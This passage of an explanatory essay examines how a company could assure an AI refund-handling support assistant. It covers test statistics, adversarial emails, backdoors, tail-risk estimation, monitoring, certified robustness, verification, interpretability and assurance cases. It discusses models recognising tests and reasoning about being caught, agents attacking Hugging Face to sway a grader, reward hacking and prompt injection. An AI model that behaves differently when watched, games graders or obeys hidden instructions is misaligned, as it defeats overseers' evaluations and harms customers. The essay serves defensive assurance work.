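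The bound also depends on where the emails come from. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that test cases must be statistically representative of use, and knew of no way to apply a result from one setting to another. A test with no failures at a furniture shop is weak evidence about a shop that sells phones. 3,000 emails are not 3,000 independent trials if they come from a week when one lorry broke down and 400 customers wrote about it. If only 300 of the emails come from customers who write poor English, the bound on wrong refusals for that group is 1%, whatever the overall figure.

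### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The calculation assumes that emails arrive by chance, but a fraudster chooses what to send. A 0.1% bound on the failure rate for ordinary emails does not limit how often an email written to cause a failure will succeed. If the model has a backdoor, an email containing the trigger phrase might work every time, even though ordinary customers would almost never write that phrase.

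The company could test with hostile emails instead. Suppose it tries 3,000 and none succeeds, but the true success rate is the 0.1% that this result still allows. A fraudster who then makes 3,000 independent tries of the same kind will succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

By the earlier equation, the number of clean trials needed to establish a bound is also the number of tries likely to get past a system that only just meets it. An honest customer with one parcel writes once or twice, but a fraudster can send 3,000 emails for almost nothing and needs only one to work. Real attackers should need fewer tries, because they learn from near misses, as the teams of attacking agents did in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment.

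Tries are not always independent, however. When CAISI repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had a 57% chance of success on each try, at least one of the 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. Some attacks must therefore have had a far smaller chance than others, which the average doesn't show. The goals also differed greatly in harm, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The company should probably report results for wrongful refunds and leaked addresses separately, since one leak could do more damage than hundreds of refunds.

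Repeating a test matters even when the wording stays the same, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to get round their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. So if the assistant refuses a hostile email once, the company can't conclude much about whether it will refuse the same email again.

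### Estimating rare failures from fewer trials

Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to measure such small probabilities. They alter the model's internal activity to make a version that misbehaves often, collect its answers, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts for a thousandth as much:

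estimated risk = average over answers x of h(x) · P_original(x) / P_altered(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. This technique, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition, and could estimate a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's internals, so the laboratory could use it but the company renting the model could not. Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request, and innocent rewording sometimes changed the risk by several orders of magnitude.

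Jones and colleagues tackle the other half of the problem, which is to predict the worst of many inputs from a few. Applied to the assistant, their method would work as follows:

1. Run each of, say, 1,000 emails many times, and record the fraction p of runs that end in a wrong refund.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = a·ψₙ + b, where ψₙ is the score that only one email in n exceeds.
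4. Extend the line to n = 50,000 to predict the worst email in a day's traffic.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk across 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but probably not to price an insurance policy. Most of these experiments used the probability the model assigned to a particular answer, which takes much less computation than running every request hundreds of times.

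Jones and colleagues assume that the later requests come from the same source as the earlier ones. They simulate only attackers who do not adapt, and they forecast at most three orders of magnitude ahead. A fraudster who studies the assistant's replies violates the same-source assumption, so the forecast is more useful for honest mistakes than for fraud.

A method can also estimate a probability precisely, but for the wrong population. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, they might find the worst tenth of a set of prompts, generate variations that are at least as bad, find the worst tenth of those, and repeat. Three steps reach a one-in-a-thousand event. With as few as 200 queries and no access to the model's internals, they estimated how often models produce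 excessively long answers. But their prompts are strings of tokens generated from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The company could use the method to rank two models, but not to predict how many of its 50,000 emails will go wrong.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past conversations with users, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write its own. Using about 1.3 million conversations stripped of identifying details, OpenAI estimated the rates of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour and compared them with the rates after release. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would mean one failure every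 four days for the assistant.

The company could do the same with its inbox each time the laboratory offers a new model, using a pretend refund tool so that no money moves. OpenAI has tried something similar with coding agents, using another model to imitate the tools. A serious gap in this test is that an old inbox contains few prompt injections, because until recently there was no assistant to attack.

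### Models that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind OpenAI's method, lists models' ability to recognise tests among the main weaknesses of existing evaluations. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

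The evidence that models recognise tests is therefore strong, but these figures do not show how much recognition changes their behaviour. OpenAI reports that models sometimes reason about what an evaluator would like and, when misbehaving, about whether anyone will catch them, which is a plausible explanation of how recognition could change behaviour. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) says only that recognition raises the suspicion that models behave differently once deployed.

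Besides suppressing misconduct, a test can provoke misconduct that would not occur in use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to influence an automated grader, and a shop's support desk has no such grader.

Running more tests does not fix either problem. If the assistant behaves well only when it recognises a test, three million clean trials will show only that it rarely fails in tests. The company can at least remove obvious clues, such as a customer called Test User with order number 12345. Using replayed emails is better still. OpenAI's forecasts were close to the later rates, which is some evidence that its replays did not distort behaviour much, at least for the failures its monitors could detect. To confirm this for the assistant, the company would need to compare its test results with its behaviour after release.

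### Monitoring after release

Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They see three uses for monitoring: confirming that a system works in real conditions, catching unforeseen outputs and gradual drift, and discovering side effects of using the system in a new setting. Their six categories of monitoring cover much more than security. For the assistant, they would include whether its refund decisions are still right, whether the service stays available, whether customers understand its replies and whether it complies with the law.

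Live traffic also solves the problem of representative sampling, since it consists of the very emails the company wants to know about. In 60 days the assistant will have handled three million of them. But the company can count only the failures that somebody notices, and many leave little or no trace:

| Failure | What the company is likely to see |
|---|---|
| The assistant pays the wrong customer | A complaint from the customer who is still waiting |
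| It pays a false claim that a clerk would have refused | Nothing, because the person who gained has no reason to report it |
| It refuses a valid £20 claim | Sometimes a complaint, but many customers will give up |
| It obeys a hidden instruction and then sends a normal reply | A line in the log of tool calls, if anyone looks |
| It gets slightly worse after a change of model | A small shift in the averages, with no single email that stands out |
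| It has a backdoor that nobody has used yet | Nothing |

Attackers deliberately conceal some attacks. Dziemian and colleagues made concealment a goal of their competition because a user who sees no sign of manipulation is likely to accept the result as legitimate. Watching for a rise in complaints is therefore a poor way to detect fraud, and a lack of complaints is not evidence of good decisions.

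Random audits help with every row except the last. If a clerk checks 100 randomly chosen decisions by the assistant each day, a month without errors gives a bound of 0.1% on the error rate, this time for real emails. But audits are slow to reveal a change. If the error rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the clerk should find about six errors a month instead of three, but even at the old rate, six or more would occur by chance in about one month in twelve. The company might need several months to be sure that anything had changed, and by then the laboratory may have replaced the model again.

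NIST warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating, and suggests using AI tools to read the full records. Such a tool could read all 50,000 emails a day and pass the doubtful ones to a clerk. People still had to confirm what CAISI's own tool found, and it may have missed some cases. Any cases the email tool missed would loosen the bound, as the imperfect checker's misses do.

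Many of the obstacles that Rao and colleagues report are organisational. One workshop participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others did not know what to do after detecting an anomaly. Information is also scattered. The laboratory knows when it changes the model, and the shop knows that complaints have gone up, but the software company may hear about neither. Confidentiality agreements and customers' privacy can prevent the three from pooling their logs.

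None of this would detect an unused backdoor, because there is no failure to log until someone sends the trigger. Finding one in advance requires a different kind of access. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched for a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The company selling the assistant would be in that team's position, since it has neither the training data nor the weights.

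## What mathematical proof and inspection of a model's internals can establish

However many emails the company tests, it may miss one that makes the assistant fail. A proof can cover every input of a stated kind, including inputs nobody has thought of. Inspecting a model's internals might reveal a fault, such as a backdoor, before any email triggers it. Both methods work best on narrow, well-defined questions, but most of the company's questions about refunds are broad and loosely defined.

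### Certified robustness from noisy copies

Suppose the assistant also accepts photographs, and a classifier sorts pictures of returned heaters into "damaged" and "undamaged". A fraudster with a sound heater could adjust the pixels slightly until the classifier called it damaged. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated size alters the output. One way to get it is randomized smoothing, which works on almost any classifier:

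1. Make many copies of the photograph and add random noise to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies.
3. Return whichever answer wins the majority.
4. From the size of the majority, compute a radius within which no change to the photograph can alter the winner.

Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for this method, but their radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote alone can justify. With two possible answers it is

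R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution's cumulative function, so a fraction p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

R is a limit on the ℓ2 norm of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can change one value by 163 of the usual 255 steps, or a thousand values by about five steps each, and stay within a radius of 0.64.

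The formula follows from what happens to the copies. Altering the photograph by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap, so a small change can't shift many votes. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose votes fastest. It separates the two answers with a flat boundary at right angles to the change, and even then the winning answer keeps a share of

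Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which is R.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the formula uses a statistical lower bound. With a 0.1% chance of error allowed, the bound is about 0.78 if 90 of 100 copies agree, and the radius in the example shrinks to 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 agree, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and the same error allowance, so each of their certificates has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

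They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their classifier was certifiably right on 49% of the pictures at a radius of 0.5, and on 12% at a radius of 3. The noise also reduced accuracy on pictures that had not been attacked, to 67% at the lowest noise setting. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds.

### Where certified accuracy stands

Papers on more recent methods report much higher figures, though on different tests. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 86.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison. At a radius six times larger, the new method reached 81.0% and the earlier one 29.2%.

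The 49% and 86% figures are not directly comparable, because the new one comes from easier pictures and uses the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes. For the same radius and pixel scale, the ℓ1 norm allows an attacker fewer changes than the ℓ2 norm does. The new method also saves time by treating the model as locally linear. Neural networks are only approximately so, and the strength of the method's certificates depends on how well it accounts for the error.

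*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also applies smoothing to a security product built on a language model, adding noise to measurements of network traffic before the model decides whether they show an intruder. In tests, the detector resisted more attacks than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. A guarantee should be cautious in this way, but the test results probably overstate the detector's robustness, because the tests used attacks designed against a different model and counted only cases that the detector got right before the attack.

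The certificate may not cover what attackers do. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), a position paper, describes smoothing as protection against additive changes, meaning numbers added to the input. Stickers on a road sign might change a thousand pixel values by 100 steps each, a distance of about 12, which is far larger than any radius in Cohen and colleagues' results. The fraudster with the working heater could also photograph someone else's broken one.

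The method suits emails even less well. There is no obvious way to add a little noise to a word, and a small edit can reverse the meaning, as when "the parcel arrived" becomes "the parcel never arrived". Researchers can define other distances for text, such as the number of words changed, but a prompt injection may add a whole paragraph, which a certificate against three changed words would not cover.

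### Verifying the network itself

Formal verification of a neural network uses a program called a verifier. The verifier takes the network's weights, a set of permitted inputs and a claim about the outputs, and tries either to prove the claim for every input in the set or to find an input for which it is false.

A network with two neurons illustrates the technique. Its input x ranges from −1 to 1, its neurons compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its output is a + b. The claim to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so a verifier that bounds them separately gets a limit of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. If the verifier splits the input range at zero, b is 0 in the positive half and a is 0 in the negative half. The output is then at most 1 in both halves, which proves the claim.

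Bounding the neurons is cheap but loose, and splitting is exact but expensive, because k neurons that could go either way may produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Modern verifiers work hard to get tight bounds so that they seldom have to split. The winner of the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, combines both steps and runs them on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the entrants and the test problems, which include these:

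| Task | Weights and other parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions between aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Classifying small pictures with a transformer, the design behind language models | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The verifiers did not necessarily solve the problems on the list. Some of the claims about the largest network let only a single pixel vary. The transformers' designers shrank them to two or three layers to give the verifiers a chance, and these transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The claims about them allow each pixel value to change by one step in 255. The sentence classifier takes 30 numbers as input instead of words, so a proof about it covers a region of numbers that may not match the sentences people would write.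 Ladner and colleagues call the verification of neural networks an open problem. A large language model, with billions of weights, is far larger than any of the networks in the table.

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which engineers can overlook even when a proof is finished. The computer running the network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to a limit can fall on the other side in practice. The competition organisers tightened their rules for these borderline cases for 2026. They also deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a right one, because one false proof could do more harm than many timeouts.

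### A property nobody can write down

However fast verifiers became, the company would still have to specify what to prove. A clerk would understand the instruction "Do not help a fraudster", but a verifier needs a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Suppose the company tried to list the fraudulent emails and require that none of them leads to a refund. The list would include "My heater arrived broken, please refund me", but an honest customer might send exactly the same words. A rule based only on the text can't distinguish the two emails, because they differ only in whether the heater is actually broken.

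Narrower properties do have formal versions. One of the competition's problems, from Collins Aerospace, concerns networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. The properties to be checked include monotonicity, which means that the estimate moves in the expected direction as a sensor reading rises. The company that handles refund claims could ask for something similar if it used a small network to score them from a few numbers. It might prove that a longer delay never lowers a customer's score, or that an email's spelling score never changes it. These guarantees would help prevent unfairness, but they would not show whether the scores were any good, and they would not apply to the language model that reads the complaint.

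### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for proof covers the AI system's surroundings as well as the system itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what its designers are unsure of. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or at least puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

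For the assistant, the world model would describe customers, parcels, payments and the chance that a given claim is false. The specification might be that fraudsters receive no more than £1,000 a month. The verifier would have to show that the whole product, including the payment code, stays within that limit. The guarantee may rest on any part of the product, so the approach doesn't always require a proof about a language model's weights.

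Dalrymple and colleagues want this because they think testing can't justify enough confidence in systems as dangerous as aircraft or power stations. They compare AI with bridges, where a better theory of structures cut the collapse rate from about a quarter within ten years for those built in the 1870s to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a stronger argument for their goal than for its feasibility, because bridge builders could draw on physics and AI developers have no equivalent.

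The most obvious difficulty is the specification. To prove that a system never causes harm, someone has to define both "harm" and "cause" mathematically, and proponents of this approach accept that neither is easy to define in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or definitions suited to one setting. The figure of £1,000 a month is a definition of the second kind, but it ignores the honest customers whom a cautious assistant would turn away, so the company would need another specification for them.

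The world model may be the greater obstacle. It has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and fraudsters change their methods once they learn how the assistant works. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend erring on the side of caution where the world is hard to describe. For emails, that means assuming that a customer might send any text and that the model might do anything in response. The company could then prove nothing about the model's judgement. It could guarantee only the limits in the payment code, which good system design could provide without a world model. A less cautious assumption would allow stronger conclusions, but someone would have to check it against real emails, which brings back the problems of testing.

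Some of Dalrymple and colleagues' arithmetic also holds only if there is no clever opponent. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in n cases, both fail together only once in n² cases. Two detectors that each miss one hostile email in a thousand would then both miss only one in a million. They state that the failures must be independent, but an attacker who can try again will look for an email that gets past both detectors.

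The proposal is more convincing for machinery. A requirement that the pressure in a vessel stay below a limit is easy to specify, and engineers already have good models of how pressure behaves. A controller that checked each command from an AI system against such a model could guarantee that the requirement is met, whatever the system had learned.

### Machine-checked proofs of the surrounding code

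Proofs have become much easier to produce since 2024. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines in the programming language Lean, too many for anyone to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, people can trust it anyway because a small program called a kernel checks each step against basic logical rules. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

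The same arrangement suits the ordinary code in an AI product. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents for their proof of one large program, a kernel. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem have applied the idea to many smaller programs, according to RBC-Ukraine. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The proofs concern the compiled instructions that a processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

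The attempt to prove the code correct exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, took about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory to trigger, so a fuzzer trying small random files would be unlikely to find it. Another let a counter drop below zero during decompression, which allowed a program to write outside its permitted memory. Another was in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. A product that accepts customers' photographs and attachments depends on libraries like these.

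The guarantees hold only for the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. So far they cover programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simulated version of Linux. They would not have covered the Therac-25's race conditions.

Specifications are a limit here too, though a less severe one. A reviewer could approve the rule "no refund exceeds £50", and an AI system could prove that the payment code obeys it. The proof would be valid, and the assistant could still pay £90 on one order in two parts. The company needs a different rule:

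for every order, the sum of all refunds ≤ £50

A separate experiment by Anthropic suggests that a model finds many more logic bugs when it is given the rule the code should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow. Claude Mythos 5 looked for them by trying to prove informally that the code was correct. It found 8 when it had to infer the rule from the code and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. When it reviewed the code without attempting a proof, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it. Later Claude models could recall most of the older bugs from training, so the totals may be too high, but both conditions used the same bugs and the difference between them is large.

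Several start-ups now hope to verify software on a large scale, including &Truth, whose co-founder Clark Barrett was among the researchers who proposed guaranteed safe AI. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use a program. Proofs also need upkeep. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes seven-year-old code that was still correct but that the latest version of the proving software could no longer verify. Repairing the proof would have taken days, so he gave the job to an AI agent. His employer, AdaCore, sells tools for this kind of work, but a company that updates its product every month would still face the problem he describes.

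A proof is probably worth the effort for the payment code, because the code is short, rarely changes, and has rules that are easy to state. Engineers now believe the code enforces the refund limit because they have read it. A proof would let a machine check this, though it would not show whether a particular refund was deserved.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. For each token it reads, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The model's weights stay the same from one input to the next, but its activations change and contain information that may not appear in the reply.

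A linear probe is the simplest tool. Researchers record the activations when a concept is present and when it is absent, and find a direction v that separates the two groups. For new activations h, they compute

score = v · h

and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A probe is cheap enough to run on every email, but it looks for only one thing, which someone has to choose in advance.

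*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method, which trains two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

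Anthropic researchers used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the activations indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test, although nothing it wrote mentioned a test. Developers who rely on tests need to know this, and they could not have learned it from the model's answers. The researchers confirmed the findings with other methods. This mattered because training rewards descriptions that are useful to the second model, whether or not they are true, so a fluent description can be wrong.

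They also ran a blind test in which AI agents investigated a model that other people had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the new tool did better than agents using other methods, and some succeeded without seeing the training data, whereas the team without training data in the earlier exercise failed. Still, the agents were looking for a planted fault, and the testers could check their findings against a known answer. Nobody has such an answer when an inspection of a commercial model finds nothing. A proof by Goldwasser and colleagues already rules out a general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor.

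### Misses and false alarms

Researchers once hoped to explain models completely by breaking their activations down into "features", combinations of neurons that seemed to stand for single concepts, and cataloguing them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the problems that followed. Different teams found different features in the same model. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no visible connection to religion. When researchers used the features for practical tasks such as detecting lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

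A feature that responds to unrelated text produces false alarms, which matter more when the fault is rare. Suppose the assistant acts wrongly on 50 of a day's 50,000 emails. A monitor that caught 90% of those cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise 45 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be correct. A clerk could check the 545 flagged emails instead of all 50,000. But a monitor that automatically blocked every flagged refund would wrongly hold up about 500 customers a day and still miss five wrong actions.

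Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, meaning they get a good score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that detect the signal as the model runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on an evaluation, so such a probe might have given an early warning. Its value would depend on the two error rates in the calculation above, measured on the kind of work the agents were doing.

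The two best-known industrial interpretability teams have both lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team gave up on completely reverse-engineering models in favour of solving practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later and now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic runs monitors on its products that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

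Lindsey also explains why inspecting models' internals has become more urgent. Developers have mostly monitored models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than its predecessors could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In their October practices, the US agencies ask developers to monitor agents' reasoning, but the written part may be getting less informative. Inspection therefore has to improve for monitoring to stay as good as it was.

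Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that interpretability could help set bounds on a model's possible errors, and that the lack of such bounds keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work. Today's interpretability tools can give a developer a reason to investigate, and can sometimes explain a failure that has already happened, but they don't provide bounds such as "fewer than one refund in a thousand goes to the wrong order".

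Because the company rents its model, it also cannot get most of this evidence itself. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and internal systems. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research, another of the four, will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may remove confidential evidence behind them. The company selling the assistant would have to rely on published reports like these and ask whether they describe the version it rents.

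## How an assurance case combines incomplete evidence

By now the company selling the support assistant could have test results from a few thousand emails, two months of logs and perhaps an outside assessor's report on the language model. Its engineers have also read the code that enforces the refund limit, and may have proved it correct. A shop wants to know whether the assistant is fit to deal with its customers, and no single piece of this evidence is enough to show that. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

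### Arguments, checklists and certificates

Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The railway, offshore oil and military aviation industries adopted them later. Many engineers draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which was developed at the University of York. Each diagram starts with a top claim, branches into subclaims and ends in evidence. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

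In these industries the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that it has met it. With a checklist, a standards body decides in advance what every maker must do, and an inspector confirms that the maker has done it. Checklists take little work and stop people forgetting things. But a maker can answer yes to "Does the product limit the refunds a model can issue?" whether the limit is £50 or £50,000. The people who wrote the checklist also left out their reasons for thinking that its items add up to a secure product, and they probably had a different product in mind.

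Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, requires more reasoning than a checklist does. The maker writes down the threats, the product's security functions and why those functions are enough. A licensed laboratory then evaluates a named version of the product in a stated configuration, and a certification body issues a certificate. The scheme's best-known grades, from 1 to 7, measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how much harm it could do in a particular shop. If the AI laboratory replaced the assistant's model, the certificate would still cover only the old one. An assurance case would also be out of date, but its structure would show which parts of the argument depended on the old model.

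### A case for the refund limit

Suppose the company's top claim is that no email from a stranger can cause the assistant to refund more than £50 on any order. A "stranger" here has an ordinary email account and no access to the company's or the shop's systems. The claim could rest on four subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the payment code can move money | No other program holds the payment provider's key | A developer left a copy of the key in an old test program |
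| The payment code never lets an order's refunds total more than £50 | Code review or a machine-checked proof | Two £30 requests arrive together, and the code approves both before recording either |
| No email can change the limit | Changing it takes a manager's login, which the assistant doesn't have | Another of the assistant's tools can open the settings page |
| The shop is running the code that the engineers checked | The installed program's hash matches | Nobody has compared the hashes since installation |

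If all four subclaims are true, the top claim follows whatever the model does, so the company doesn't need to know how often hostile emails fool the model. Tests can still help check the subclaims. Engineers can replace the model with a small program that asks for refunds in every awkward way they can think of, including simultaneous requests, negative amounts and foreign currencies. They could run a million of these tests in an afternoon without a clerk to judge the results, because adding up the payments for each order shows whether any went over £50. The payment provider's statements are better evidence than the assistant's logs, since they would also show money that left by another route.

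Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts them by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as the two simultaneous requests. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, logs written by the payment code can't show payments that bypassed it.

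An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the subclaims to the conclusion, so the conclusion may be false even if every subclaim is true. Suppose a fraudster's email gets the assistant to recommend a £400 refund, and a busy clerk forwards the instruction to the payment team, who pay it by hand. If the company counts that as the assistant causing a refund, the top claim is false even though all four subclaims are true. The company would have to narrow the claim to refunds that no person approves, and argue separately that its clerks check recommendations properly.

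*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict rule for finishing such an argument, under which the top claim has no support until someone has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The company could refute the doubt about simultaneous requests by making the code handle one refund per order at a time and retesting it. It might accept as a residual doubt the possibility that the database software has an undiscovered bug. A finished case still covers only the claims it makes, so the limit on total refunds would need its own claim.

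### When the claim is that the assistant never misleads a customer

The company could draw the same sort of diagram for the claim that the assistant never misleads a customer, but the argument would be much weaker.

Ordinary code can fill in delivery dates and refund amounts from the order database, so a subclaim that these are correct could be almost as strong as the one about the refund limit. But a reply can mislead even if every fact in it is correct. If a customer asks whether a heater is safe to leave on overnight, the assistant might truthfully answer that the heater passed its factory tests but leave out that the manufacturer has since recalled it.

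No one has a rule for picking out misleading replies, so clerks would have to judge a sample. If they found none in 3,000 replies from ordinary traffic, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand by the rule of three, and that limit would not apply to replies to hostile emails. The logs won't help much either, because customers who have been misled usually don't know it.

More testing would lower the one-in-a-thousand figure, but no amount of testing can support a claim of "never". In the refund case, the top claim followed from the subclaims by logic alone. Here the company has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to support the top claim, and it has to do so again whenever the model changes.

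I think the company should weaken the claim until the evidence supports it. It might say that fewer than one in 500 replies to ordinary emails about recent orders is misleading, which allows for clerks missing half of the misleading replies. It might also say that any email mentioning smoke, heat or injury goes to a person. These claims are less attractive as advertising, but a shop could use them to decide whether to buy.

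### AMLAS and machine learning components

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at York (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide reusable patterns for assurance arguments about machine-learning components and a process for producing the supporting evidence. The process has six stages: defining the component's role in the wider system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian-recognition component of an emergency braking system and reports 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

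The company could use AMLAS for the classifier that sorts photographs of returned heaters. It would start with what the shop can tolerate, such as one false claim in fifty getting through, and use that to set requirements for the classifier's accuracy and for how well it handles photographs taken in dim kitchens or with cheap phones. At the data stage, the company would have to argue that its training photographs resemble the ones customers send. A test score alone would not establish this, and a reviewer who knew the shop could challenge the argument.

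AMLAS fits the language model less well. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS assumes supervised learning that is finished before the model goes into use, and its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. The assistant's model was also trained in other ways, and the laboratory holds the records, so the company has no evidence for the data and training stages. The company would have to rely more on verification and on limits imposed outside the model.

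### Cases for frontier models

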